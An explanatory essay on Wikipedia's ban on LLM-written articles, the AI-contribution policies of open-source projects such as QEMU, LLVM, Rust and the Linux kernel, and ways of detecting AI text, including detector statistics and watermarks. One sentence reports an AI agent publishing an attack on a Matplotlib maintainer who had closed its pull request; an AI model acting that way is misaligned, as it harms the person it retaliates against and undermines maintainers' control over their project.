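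Shifting this burden makes sense if faults in LLM text are common and take a lot of work to find. The best figures come from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the articles it had flagged as AI-written cited fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because the cited sources did not support what the articles said. A quick check for fake sources is therefore of little use, since it would miss the problem in at least 60 of every 100 flagged articles. To find those, someone has to get hold of the sources and read them. The figures do not show how much worse LLMs are than human newcomers, who also misuse sources.

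How much good work the ban prevents depends on how carefully LLM users check the output. Experienced editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said they assessed whether the output improved an article, verified its facts and rewrote it heavily to suit Wikipedia's style. One said that even with every tool available, "you are still the last one to make the decision". The English Wikipedia guideline forbids such editors from starting with a generated paragraph, even if they check every sentence and the finished text breaks no other policy. But the editor NicheSports, quoted in The Slop's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, says that "almost no one reviews LLM-generated content sufficiently". Interviews with a few experienced editors are not enough to disprove this, and *LLMs in Wikipedia* also found that newcomers had not yet developed the judgment the task requires.

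The time volunteers spend checking for each generated paragraph they keep depends on the proportion that are good. Suppose a volunteer needs half an hour to check a paragraph against its sources. If one in five is good, volunteers spend two and a half hours checking for each one they keep, and could probably have written a better one in that time. If four in five are good, they spend less than 40 minutes, and rejecting all generated paragraphs begins to look wasteful. People who want to judge text by its quality can reasonably expect better models to raise the proportion, but they have not convinced Wales. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he granted that newer models hallucinate less but called the problem still "very, very bad".

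One compromise would be to let only editors with a record of careful work draft with LLMs, much as the bot policy expects applicants to have experience. But volunteers would then have to decide who qualifies, and newcomers might resent being excluded.

A ban also reduces participation. Froneman describes an unresolved tension between protecting the encyclopedia's reliability and using AI to bring in more people and knowledge from fields that Wikipedia has historically neglected. Someone who knows a lot about a region's history but writes English poorly might produce a good article with an LLM's help but not without it. The exceptions help this person only a little, because turning rough notes into readable paragraphs goes beyond basic copyediting.

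Enforcement is harder still, because volunteers often cannot tell whether an LLM wrote something. One participant in the German vote called the ban well-intentioned but "not enforceable" without detection methods and procedures. A ban also gives editors a reason to hide their LLM use. The information page tells them to mention it in their edit summaries, but an editor who admits to generating a paragraph gives others clear grounds for removing it, while one who says nothing may well go undetected. The failed proposal would have encouraged disclosure, at least on paper, by making it a condition for accepting the text.

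People who did not use AI can also be harmed. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article and failing to get redress. The editor also describes a dispute in which the writer of an article on Fern Cave, a Californian site important to the Modoc people, had to deny using AI four times, and mentions "credible reports" that several people have left the German edition after unfair accusations. This is one aggrieved person's account, and it does not establish how often such things happen. But a rule based on quality would at least let the accused respond with evidence that the sources support the text, which is much easier than proving that they wrote it themselves. Both editions try to limit the harm by requiring more than suspicion, or a suspicious style, before anyone imposes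 a sanction.

Defenders of the ban can accept much of this. Wikipedia enforces many of its rules imperfectly, such as the one against undisclosed paid editing, and a rule can influence people who will never be caught breaking it. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, told Adair that LLM text had long been frowned upon and that it was good to make this official. A newcomer who reads a clear prohibition knows what is forbidden, whereas one told to check LLM output carefully may sincerely believe a quick skim was enough. David Lovett, a veteran editor, also told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but thought it should be stricter.

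Some supporters also value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it was important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans", and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. German supporters wanted Wikipedia to distinguish itself from what they called AI garbage elsewhere on the internet. Readers who prefer machine-written articles can already ask a chatbot or consult Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched with roughly 800,000 such articles. LLMs are also trained on Wikipedia, so if an LLM's mistake gets into an article, later models may repeat it with what looks like independent support.

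Wikipedia has included bot-generated articles since 2002, when Rambot added 30,000 of them, so it is not the "purely human-written corpus" that IBTimes UK says the ban protects. The ban's exception for translation also lets in machine-written sentences. But an LLM does much more of the author's job than Rambot did, because it generates the wording and often the facts as well. A person had written Rambot's sentences, and anyone could trace its numbers to the census.

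Lebleu has argued that speculation about future technology distracts editors from the problems they have now, and that they can revisit any decision in a few years. If models become reliable enough that their paragraphs need no more checking than a good editor's, verifiability and reviewers' time will mostly stop being reasons to restrict AI text. Editors will then have to decide whether they want people to write the encyclopedia even if a machine could do it equally well.

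## Rules on AI-written code in open-source projects

Open-source maintainers can refuse any pull request for any reason, so they have never needed a rule like Wikipedia's to keep out AI-written work. Many projects have adopted rules anyway, partly so that reviewers don't have to justify each refusal from scratch. Until August 2026, reviewers of the Rust programming language's main code repository relied on unpublished moderation notes, and newcomers didn't understand why their pull requests were closed. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, describes the choice as between an unofficial list of notes and "something we stand by publicly".

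The rules fall into four types. Some projects ban AI-written code, some make contributors disclose it, some require a person who understands the change and takes responsibility for it, and some no longer accept unsolicited changes from outsiders. Many projects combine these rules, and several changed theirs in the second half of 2026.

### Outright bans

In spring 2024, Gentoo, a version of Linux, and NetBSD, a separate operating system, were among the first projects to restrict AI-written code (Tom's Hardware, *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*). Under NetBSD's new guideline, such code "is presumed to be tainted code", meaning that the project may have no right to distribute it (NetBSD, *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). NetBSD's developers could still commit it with written approval from core, the group that leads the project.

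Open Source Says No, a catalogue updated on November 11, 2026, lists 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions. Contributions to Servo, a browser engine, "must not include content generated by large language models". The maintainers of stb, a set of code libraries, also refuse bug reports that an AI has analysed. Meilisearch, a search engine, bans generated content only in "external contributions", so its own developers may use it. The catalogue relies partly on readers' suggestions, so it doesn't show how common bans are.

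QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, banned contributions made with AI until December 2026. Under its *Code provenance* rules, maintainers would "decline any contribution if use of AI is either known or suspected". In May, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* to relax the ban, arguing that it had become harder to justify as the tools improved. The new rules allow small AI-written changes if contributors label them and take responsibility for them, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). QEMU's developers postponed a decision on large changes because they had not reached agreement.

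In November, Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban on AI-written code with a policy of reducing such code while allowing exceptions (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026). In autumn 2026, however, nyalldawson proposed in *Add QEP428* that QGIS, a mapping program, change its AI policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED".

### Compulsory disclosure

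Fedora, another version of Linux, approved a policy in October 2025 that allowed AI assistance but required contributors to disclose it when a significant part of their work came unchanged from a tool. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had a similar requirement for much of 2026. Under its *AI Coding Assistants* guidance as of September, contributors added an "Assisted-by" line to changes made with an LLM's help.

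Kernel developers disagreed about what the line should contain. It originally named the model. In July, Corbet proposed in *coding-assistants* simplifying this to "LLM". One developer thought it more useful to know how much the LLM had done, and offered sample labels ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, replied that the kernel should drop the general rule and let the maintainers of each part ask for what they needed. QEMU's "AI-used-for" label resembles those sample labels. In Bonzini's draft, contributors state whether they used AI for code, tests, documentation or research, but don't have to name the model.

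On October 8, 2026, kernel maintainers meeting in Prague decided to drop the AI tag requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called this a proposal. Posch thought it was certain to go ahead in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). The maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", according to a passage from the Linux news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, rather than in the permanent record.

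Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered critics of the decision by comparing an AI ban to a ban on text editors. The comparison is a better argument against bans than against disclosure, since a label does not stop anyone from using a tool. As on Wikipedia, the stronger objection to disclosure is that an honest label invites extra suspicion, while a contributor who says nothing may go undetected. One ready-made policy in ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies* forbids disclosure notes, on the principle that contributors' tools are their own business but everything they submit must be theirs.

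### A person who answers for the change

Under LLVM's policy, contributors may use any tool, but "there must be a human in the loop". That person counts as the author of all generated code and text, must read it before asking anyone to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. Contributors must also label substantial generated content. The policy bans all agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, except the Bazel bot. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that "nuisance contributions" made with LLMs increased during 2025.

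Matplotlib, a charting library, also expects contributors to understand and explain their changes. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a Matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request. The Linux kernel's policy is now closest to this type, because a person must still take full responsibility for every change. Under its September guidance, an AI assistant also "must never send anything itself".

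In September 2025, a participant in QEMU's *docs/code-provenance* discussion complained that 80% of LLVM's draft policy had nothing to do with AI and only restated what the project expected of everyone. Such general rules can be useful because they let a reviewer refuse a change that its contributor cannot explain, without working out who or what wrote it.

The drawback is that reviewers have to ask, and the answers may also come from an LLM. Nelson describes contributors who paste reviewers' comments into an LLM and paste its reply back, and remarks, "If we wanted an LLM's opinion, we could have asked it ourselves." QEMU's December rules forbid this. Only people may write to maintainers, submit changes or report problems, though they may use AI to correct their grammar.

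Rust's developers decide by consensus and disagree about AI, so they could not have chosen a simple ban or blanket permission. Some find AI valuable, while others consider its effects on society and the climate bad enough to rule out any use. Nelson contrasts Rust with projects where one leader can settle the question, such as the programming language Zig, which allows "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose".

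### Closure to outsiders

Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that GitHub now lets maintainers reserve pull requests for collaborators, people whom a project has already allowed to change its code. In January 2026 the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing outsiders' pull requests. QEMU automatically closes pull requests on GitHub because it takes changes by mailing list instead. curl, a program for transferring data, removed an incentive to report vulnerabilities by ending the bug bounty that paid people for doing so.

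Some open-source projects were closed to outside contributions before LLMs existed. The developers of SQLite, a database found in most phones, have long described it as open-source but "not open-contribution", because they want to be certain that nobody else holds copyright in any of its code.

Chiang argues that closing a project to outside contributors deals with the volume of bad submissions but not with trust. Attackers published malicious versions of xz, a compression tool, and spread the Shai-Hulud worm, both through developer accounts that projects already trusted. Closure also keeps out careful newcomers, which is why some projects prefer lists of contributors whom others have vouched for.

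| Type of rule | What a reviewer has to establish | Whether an agent may submit work unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Whether AI produced any of it | No |
| Compulsory disclosure | Whether the contributor disclosed all AI use | Possibly, unless a person must also sign for it |
| A person who answers for the change | Whether the contributor understands it | No |
| Closure to outsiders | Whether the account has permission | Only from an account the project has admitted |

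The last is by far the easiest to establish, since the hosting site can check it automatically.

### Certifying the right to contribute

Many projects, including QEMU and the Linux kernel, require every contributor to sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. By signing, contributors certify one of three things: they wrote at least part of the change and may submit it under the project's licence; the change builds on earlier work whose licence allows this; or they received the change from someone who had certified one of these things, and have not altered it.

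An LLM's output does not fit any of these descriptions well. Its training data usually includes much code under incompatible licences, and it may reproduce some of this code without the user noticing. A contributor could therefore sign the DCO in good faith and still be wrong. An agent working alone cannot sign, because under the kernel's rules "Only humans can legally certify" the DCO. It would have to omit the required sign-off line or make a certification it has no standing to make.

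Bonzini's proposal for QEMU argued only that the legal risk of accepting AI-written code now looked smaller, since projects that accepted it had not run into serious legal trouble and companies such as Red Hat considered the risk acceptable. But a group of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing and has no practical way to tell from reading code whether a model copied it. The draft therefore allowed AI mainly where a mistake would be easy to undo, in tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. A maintainer can delete and rewrite a short fix that turns out to be copied, but replacing a core component might mean rewriting everything built on it.

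The draft also let maintainers agree to larger AI-written changes. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected that this consent addressed only one of the two reasons for limiting AI. Maintainers can reasonably volunteer their own time to review more code, but one maintainer's consent does not reduce a legal risk shared by the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was implausible.

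Maydell was least enthusiastic about generated documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers check documentation, which should record what developers intended rather than what the code does. Tsirkin saw a benefit for non-native English speakers, who include many of QEMU's contributors.

LPAR raises the opposite copyright problem, that nobody may own AI-written code. The kernel's licence relies on copyright to make companies that distribute modified versions share their source code. In the United States, people who register a work must identify the parts that AI generated, so LPAR argues that dropping the disclosure tag will make the licence impossible to enforce there. This is probably an overstatement, because people wrote most of the kernel before LLMs existed, and they or their employers still hold that copyright. The argument would be stronger if generated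 code gradually replaced the old code.

### Security reports and long-term upkeep

A maintainer who dismisses a doubtful security report may leave a real vulnerability open, whereas a Wikipedia editor loses little by removing a doubtful paragraph. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a sharp rise in reports to QEMU from about March 2026. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a purpose-built test program, but the problem was simply that QEMU aborted when given corrupted data. Even after working that out, Bennée could not tell whether the bug mattered and thought an expert would have to look.

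Many genuine bugs will also stay unfixed. Around two-thirds of QEMU's code has maintainers who can actively look after it, but nearly half of the open confidential issues are in undermaintained parts, where probably nobody will get to them. Bennée asks people who automate bug searches to propose fixes as well. The kernel's stricter guidance required an assistant to try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, then write and test a fix, while a person decided what to send.

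Somebody also has to maintain every accepted change, perhaps for decades, and remember why it works as it does. Nelson cares less about the code in a pull request than about whether the author understands that code and has planned how it will change. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests in August 2026, so even correct code competes for reviewers' attention.

Beginner tasks show most clearly that maintainers want more than working code. Many projects label small, well-described bugs "good first issue" so that newcomers can learn by fixing them. An experienced maintainer could often fix such a bug faster than explain it, but explaining it may produce a new maintainer. These issues would also be ideal for an agent that searches for bugs to fix. LLVM forbids using AI on them because even a good generated fix uses up the issue without a newcomer learning from it.

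### The debate over OpenStreetMap's website

The software behind OpenStreetMap's website is an open-source project with different maintainers and rules from the map. In spring 2026 its developers discussed how to handle "zero-effort" AI pull requests. Norman (2026), commenting on April 1 in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, warned that any document would help only "those willing to be helped", and that low-effort users were unlikely to read one.

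Norman was about to suggest treating pull requests more strictly if they failed the project's automatic tests, but then looked at the data and found that most AI pull requests passed. Norman gave no figures, but the finding is plausible because a coding agent can run the tests itself and revise its code until they pass. Norman thought stricter treatment might still be part of a solution but wouldn't be enough.

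The next day, Brasero proposed a policy anyway in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?* (2026). Brasero, who admitted to a strong prejudice against generative AI, wanted a human in the loop and no generated code for beginner tasks. First-time contributors would also have to pass a "Van Halen test". The rock band Van Halen's contract demanded a bowl of M&Ms without any brown ones, so the band could tell at a glance whether the concert's promoter had read the contract. A similar detail in the contribution rules would be a better test of whether contributors had read them than a checkbox, which people tick without reading. Brasero did not think the project could make contributors prove that they had reviewed their work, and expected maintainers to rely on instinct.

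Such a test might catch careless people more often than agents, which can read a long policy in a second. Some projects have begun to take advantage of this. QEMU put its new rules in AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents read before starting work. An agent may therefore see the rules even if its user never does, though it may not follow them. A policy may work more slowly on people. Petridis (2026) argues in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that such statements are meant to shape social norms, which does not require every careless contributor to read them.

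Brasero also quoted an argument from the AGENTS.md file of llama.cpp, a program for running LLMs on ordinary computers. According to the file, most maintainers already have AI tools, so an entirely generated pull request "provides no value", because they "could generate the same code themselves". Contributors add value through their expertise, their dealings with other people and their commitment to maintaining the code. When someone pastes an open issue into an agent and forwards the result, the maintainer gains almost nothing and still has to review a stranger's code. The maintainer would get more useful results by running the same agent with instructions drawn from years of work on the project.

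The argument assumes that maintainers have the time and money to do this. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, now involve AI. The early AI fixes de Icaza saw were often wrong, but over the past year they have mostly been "in the right ballpark". Before AI contributions, users mainly sent bug reports, and de Icaza fixed the bugs on free evenings. A generated patch can save a maintainer that time if its sender has tested it. It can be even more useful if the sender owns a device that the maintainer lacks, or noticed a bug that nobody else had.

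### The debate over PostGIS's diversity statement

In June 2026, the developers of PostGIS, which adds geographic data to the PostgreSQL database, debated whether AI contributors might already be entitled to a welcome. Darafei Praliaskouski argued that AIs "are covered by existing diversity statement", which promises a welcome "No matter how you identify yourself or how others perceive you". Other communities had treated Praliaskouski as "not human enough" for writing non-British English, and Praliaskouski did not want PostGIS to measure how human its contributors were. On this view, a project can exclude a spambot for its spam but not merely for being a bot.

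Troxel (2026), in *LLM policy*, called applying the statement to programs "a completely unreasonable interpretation". Troxel argued that essentially everyone had understood it to concern individual people, and that the community had never discussed extending it, let alone agreed to. Applying it to programs would more or less assume that they have the same rights as people. Troxel was sorry that Praliaskouski had been mistreated but did not accept that this made it wrong to mistreat "non-human entities". People may also object to bots in a space meant for human interaction, even if the bots do not spam.

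Troxel has the better reading of the statement, which was almost certainly not meant to settle the standing of software. But even if AIs have no rights, Praliaskouski's experience supports a narrower point, that reviewers who treat unusual English as a sign of AI will sometimes exclude the people the statement was written to protect. A project that wants to admit agents can also expressly permit them to submit changes, as the "AI Allowed" policy on ai-policy.dev does.

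## Detecting AI work from the contribution itself

Contributors seldom disclose that they used AI, so reviewers who enforce these rules have to look for signs of it in the contribution. *Signs of AI writing*, an extensive field guide from Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, gives editors examples from real articles, drafts and comments. It is advice rather than policy.

At best, such signs show that an LLM produced the text. They can't show whether an agent posted it or a person pasted it in, because both may use the same model. The account's behaviour is more useful for telling which happened.

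### Text that only a chatbot would leave

The strongest evidence is material that nobody would type on purpose. Someone who copies a chatbot's reply into an article may include its opening words, "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a remark about the model's last training update. Text copied from ChatGPT has also contained placeholder codes where its interface would have displayed a citation. Links copied from it can carry a label naming ChatGPT as the site that sent the visitor. This label is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone found the source through ChatGPT, which English Wikipedia allows.

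Markdown is another common leftover from chatbots, which by default put asterisks around bold text and hash marks before headings, whereas Wikipedia has its own markup. As of October 2026, WikiProject AI Cleanup lists Markdown among the most common signs of newly generated text, along with AI-written edit summaries, the notes in which editors explain their changes. An LLM tends to write a formal paragraph where a human editor might write "typo". Markdown alone doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the text, because some Wikipedia editors are programmers who use it every day.

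404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* covers the August 2025 rule that allows quick deletion of AI-generated pages only when they contain the most objective signs of AI use, such as messages addressed to the chatbot's user and references that cannot be real. Grand phrasing or a high score from a detector is not enough.

Leftover traces of AI generation mostly catch people who did not read what they pasted. They are also easy to remove, and well-meaning editors sometimes remove them. If a volunteer tidies the stray asterisks in a generated article without checking its claims, the article is no more accurate, but the next reviewer has less reason to be suspicious. WikiProject AI Cleanup therefore asks editors not to treat signs of AI writing as the problem to be fixed.

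### References that do not support the text

Invented references used to be nearly as good a clue as leftovers. A reviewer could search for a cited book and find that it did not exist, or check its ISBN, the number that identifies it. The last digit of a modern ISBN is calculated from the others, so a random number fails the check about nine times in ten. A typing mistake could explain one wrong digit, but it is much harder to explain why the book, author and publisher cannot be found.

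Such references have become rarer. The more common problem now is a real source that does not contain the claim, as in the articles that Wiki Education flagged. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, described the same problem in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on October 21, 2026. Volunteers now check citations and editing history as well as looking for stock phrases, according to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the interview and the project.

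The report gives the example of the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. An LLM had written passages of the article and cited German and French sources that existed but were off-topic. The French one was about a different organism. Clicking the links would not have revealed the problem, because they led to real publications, and an English-speaking reviewer would have needed some French to see what was wrong.

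Citations to books are even harder to check. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an AI-translated draft on the La Bourdonnaye family of France that cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin. Lebleu looked up the page and found that it did not support the claim. A precise page number usually makes a citation look more trustworthy, but an LLM can easily add one whether or not the page supports the claim.

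Newer models have not solved this. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said at a September 2026 panel that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source is "where AI usually completely breaks down". Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises the panel. A likely reason is that a chatbot with web search can find a good source but still write partly from its training data. The sentence may then be true and the source relevant, even though the sentence was not based on that source.

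Volunteers check a suspicious passage by looking for its claim in the cited source. If the claim isn't there, the project's cleanup guide suggests checking the author's other recent additions and the article's first version to see how far the problem extends. One volunteer has built an AI tool to find citations that don't match their claims, but Lebleu told IEEE Spectrum that the tool makes mistakes too.

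A citation that fails verification is weaker evidence of AI use than a chatbot's greeting left in the text, because people also misread sources or cite books they haven't opened. But it is a better reason to remove the text, because the editor doesn't have to prove that an LLM was involved.

Even a citation that matches its source may now be worth little, because an LLM may have written the source. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. In November 2026, LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reported that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references led to 2,187 of these sites. Truong (2026), in *IA et faux médias*, announced that Wikimédia France, the French organisation that supports Wikipedia, was working with Next on a moderation tool aimed at such sites. These references do not show that AI wrote the Wikipedia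 articles, because human editors could easily have mistaken the sites for ordinary local news.

### Style

LLMs tend to replace unusual facts with common phrases, because they learn which words usually go together. WikiProject AI Cleanup gives the example of an "inventor of the first train-coupling device" who becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The new description sounds more impressive and could apply to hundreds of people.

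Models also exaggerate the importance of ordinary things. One generated passage described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another presented the Spanish colonists' renaming of the Philippine town Bakunutan to Bacnotan as an example of "the transformative power of unity in shaping its identity". In articles on animals and plants, LLMs often dwell on conservation even when the species' status is unknown and nobody is seriously trying to protect it.

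The signs of AI writing change as models change. In 2023, a few editors noticed similar unnatural phrases in different articles, reproduced the style with ChatGPT and used its catchphrases to find more, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of Lebleu's interview, gives the example "stands as a testament". By 2025, volunteers relied more on structural habits, such as listing things in threes or denying one description before offering another. In October 2026, the most common signs included vague statements that two things are connected, disclaimers about the availability of sources, and too much emphasis on which media had covered a subject.

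None of these habits proves AI authorship by itself. LLMs learned them from people, and the same phrases appear in editorials, blogs and fan fiction. Several together are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they would be if the signs were independent. If two independent signs were each three times as common in AI text as in human text, finding both would raise the odds of AI authorship ninefold. But a person who writes "pivotal moment" is also more likely to write "enduring legacy", so the second phrase adds less evidence than the first.

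People often overestimate their ability to recognise AI text by its style. WikiProject AI Cleanup cites a study of German theses in which people recognised 57% of AI texts and mistook 36% of human texts for AI. In another study, expert annotators caught 90% of AI texts and mistook 3.3% of human ones for AI, while participants who rarely used LLMs did only slightly better than chance. Volunteers who clean up AI text every week may be closer to the experts, but a patroller who has just read the guide has no particular reason to assume they are too.

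Research cited in the guide suggests that people are adopting LLMs' vocabulary in speech as well as in writing. A student who has read many chatbot answers may therefore write a little like a chatbot even when working without one.

### How statistical detectors score text

Software can measure predictability more consistently than a reader can. Binoculars, an open-source detector, starts with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). If the actual next token typically has a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is about 10. LLM-written text usually has low perplexity because a model mostly chooses words to which it assigns high probabilities, and other models tend to assign them high probabilities too.

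Perplexity alone would make too many mistakes. An article on an obscure beetle contains rare words whoever wrote it, while a person can write a very predictable article about a football season. Binoculars therefore also calculates cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model finds another model's predictions at the same points in the text. This gives a rough idea of how surprising a machine's version of the text would be. The score is:

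log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Suppose two beetle articles both have a bottom figure of 2.8, but the top figure is 2.1 for the first and 2.9 for the second. Dividing top by bottom gives scores of 0.75 and about 1.04. With a threshold of 0.9, Binoculars would flag only the first as AI-generated, because its score is below the threshold. Raising the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

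Other detectors are classifiers, programs trained on human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Wiki Education uses one called Pangram. GPTZero, a commercial detector, reports the probabilities that a text is entirely human, entirely AI or a mixture, but its company does not publish enough about its method for outsiders to examine it.

All of these detectors can fail when the text differs from what their developers expected. WikiProject AI Cleanup warns that paraphrasing, markup and even changes in spacing can affect the results, as can text from a model that is new to the detector. Binoculars has a particular difficulty with Wikipedia because it relies on models trained on the encyclopedia, which may rate an old human-written article as predictable simply because it was in their training data.

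### How often a flag is right

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags one in every 100 human-written texts. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how many of the texts it checks are AI-written, so it may not be 99%.

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common AI-made articles are. If 5% of 10,000 new articles are AI-made, a detector that catches 80% of AI articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag 400 AI articles and 95 human ones, so about 81% of its flags are right. If only 0.5% are AI-made, the same detector will flag 40 AI articles and about 100 human ones, so only 29% of its flags are right.

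| Who or what checks the articles | Share that are AI-made | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 5% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| The same detector | 0.5% | 40 | About 100 | 29% |
| People as accurate as the expert annotators | 5% | 450 | About 314 | 59% |
| People as accurate as the readers of German theses | 5% | 285 | 3,420 | 8% |

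The figures in the last two rows apply only if people do as well on Wikipedia articles as they did on the texts in those studies. The experts catch more AI articles than the detector, but they also wrongly accuse more than three times as many human authors.

The same calculation shows why it matters which articles a community checks with a detector. AI text is 80 times as likely as human text to trigger this detector, so a flag multiplies the odds that an article is AI-made by 80. If volunteers run it only on articles that already have a 50% chance of being AI-made, nearly 99% of its flags will be right. This holds only if the earlier suspicion came from something other than style, such as a failed citation. If a volunteer suspected an article because its prose was predictable, the detector may be responding to the same thing.

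False positives also add up for productive editors. Assuming a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, someone who writes 100 articles without AI has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors probably fall more heavily on people whose natural style resembles an LLM's. If the rate for these writers is 5%, fewer than half of the flags on their articles would be right, even if 5% of the articles were AI-made. The company behind Stack Overflow raised a similar concern about false positives in its 2023 dispute with moderators.

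### Two studies of Wikipedia articles

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, tried to estimate how much AI text the encyclopedia was receiving. They compared 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 with 2,965 from before March 2022, when few people had access to a capable LLM. They set the thresholds of GPTZero and Binoculars so that each would flag about 1% of the older articles.

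GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%, and Binoculars flagged 96. Subtracting GPTZero's expected false positive rate of 1% gave an estimate of 4.4%. The tools' flags overlapped on 45 new articles and no older ones. If their errors were unrelated, they would both wrongly flag the same article less than once among the 2,909 new ones. Agreement between two detectors is therefore strong evidence, but requiring it would have excluded most of the articles that either tool flagged.

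The flagged English articles had fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general (0.67 against 0.97) and about a fifth as many links for their length. Brooks and colleagues read the 45 that both tools had flagged and found that eight advertised something and eight took sides on political subjects. An administrator deleted one about an English estate after finding that nearly all its references were dead, one was labelled "fictional", and the house was "coincidentally up for sale at the moment".

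Not every flagged article was careless work. Three of the 45 were acknowledged translations, and some others were well structured and seemed to be by people who knew their subject. On Italian Wikipedia, Binoculars flagged 57 articles that a single prolific editor had translated from French. Machine translation can leave the same statistical traces as a chatbot, even when a human wrote the original.

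The researchers had no confirmed AI articles to test the detectors on, so they could not tell how many the detectors missed and regarded their estimate as a lower bound. The estimate also assumes that new and old articles differ mainly in AI use. It reflects the models and habits of 2024, so it is not an estimate of the share of AI text on Wikipedia now.

Wiki Education instead asked whether flagged text was any good. For *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it used the AI detector Pangram to scan all 3,078 articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them created before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles.

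At least 119 articles failed verification, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed. This is good evidence that Pangram could direct reviewers to text that needed attention, but weaker evidence that it correctly identified who had written the text, because the staff did not check a comparison group of unflagged articles.

Pangram's lack of flags on text written before ChatGPT is the better evidence on false positives. Researchers working with Wiki Education later tested it on student edits going back to 2015, without giving it the dates, and it again flagged none from before ChatGPT. But those students had never read an LLM's prose, so the result may not hold for people who have picked up its habits.

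Pangram made mistakes when Wiki Education began checking edits almost as they happened. In the second half of 2025, it produced 1,406 alerts, only 314 of them for live articles. Bibliographies and outlines caused false positives because they consist largely of fragments and formatting. The staff stopped sending alerts for those exercises and began extracting the ordinary prose before testing it. In a few other cases, Pangram correctly flagged AI-written text, but the student had copied it from an existing Wikipedia article to work on it.

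Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a flag as a reason to check sources rather than proof of AI use. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the passage that supports each claim. Participants who can do this may restore the text. The process avoids an argument about authorship that nobody can settle and gives wrongly flagged students a way to respond.

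By then, the share of student contributions that Pangram flagged had fallen from its spring 2025 peak to just above 10%. Wiki Education credits its training and early warnings, which seems plausible because many participants received an email before their text reached an article. But the share would also fall if more students successfully disguised AI text, and the staff have no good way to measure how much of it Pangram misses.

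### Watermarks

AI companies have begun to help with detection, mainly because the European Union's AI Act requires them to make generated text identifiable by machines. Text from Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 carries a watermark worldwide, and Anthropic plans to add one to older models, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. In October, OpenAI announced its own system for users in the EU.

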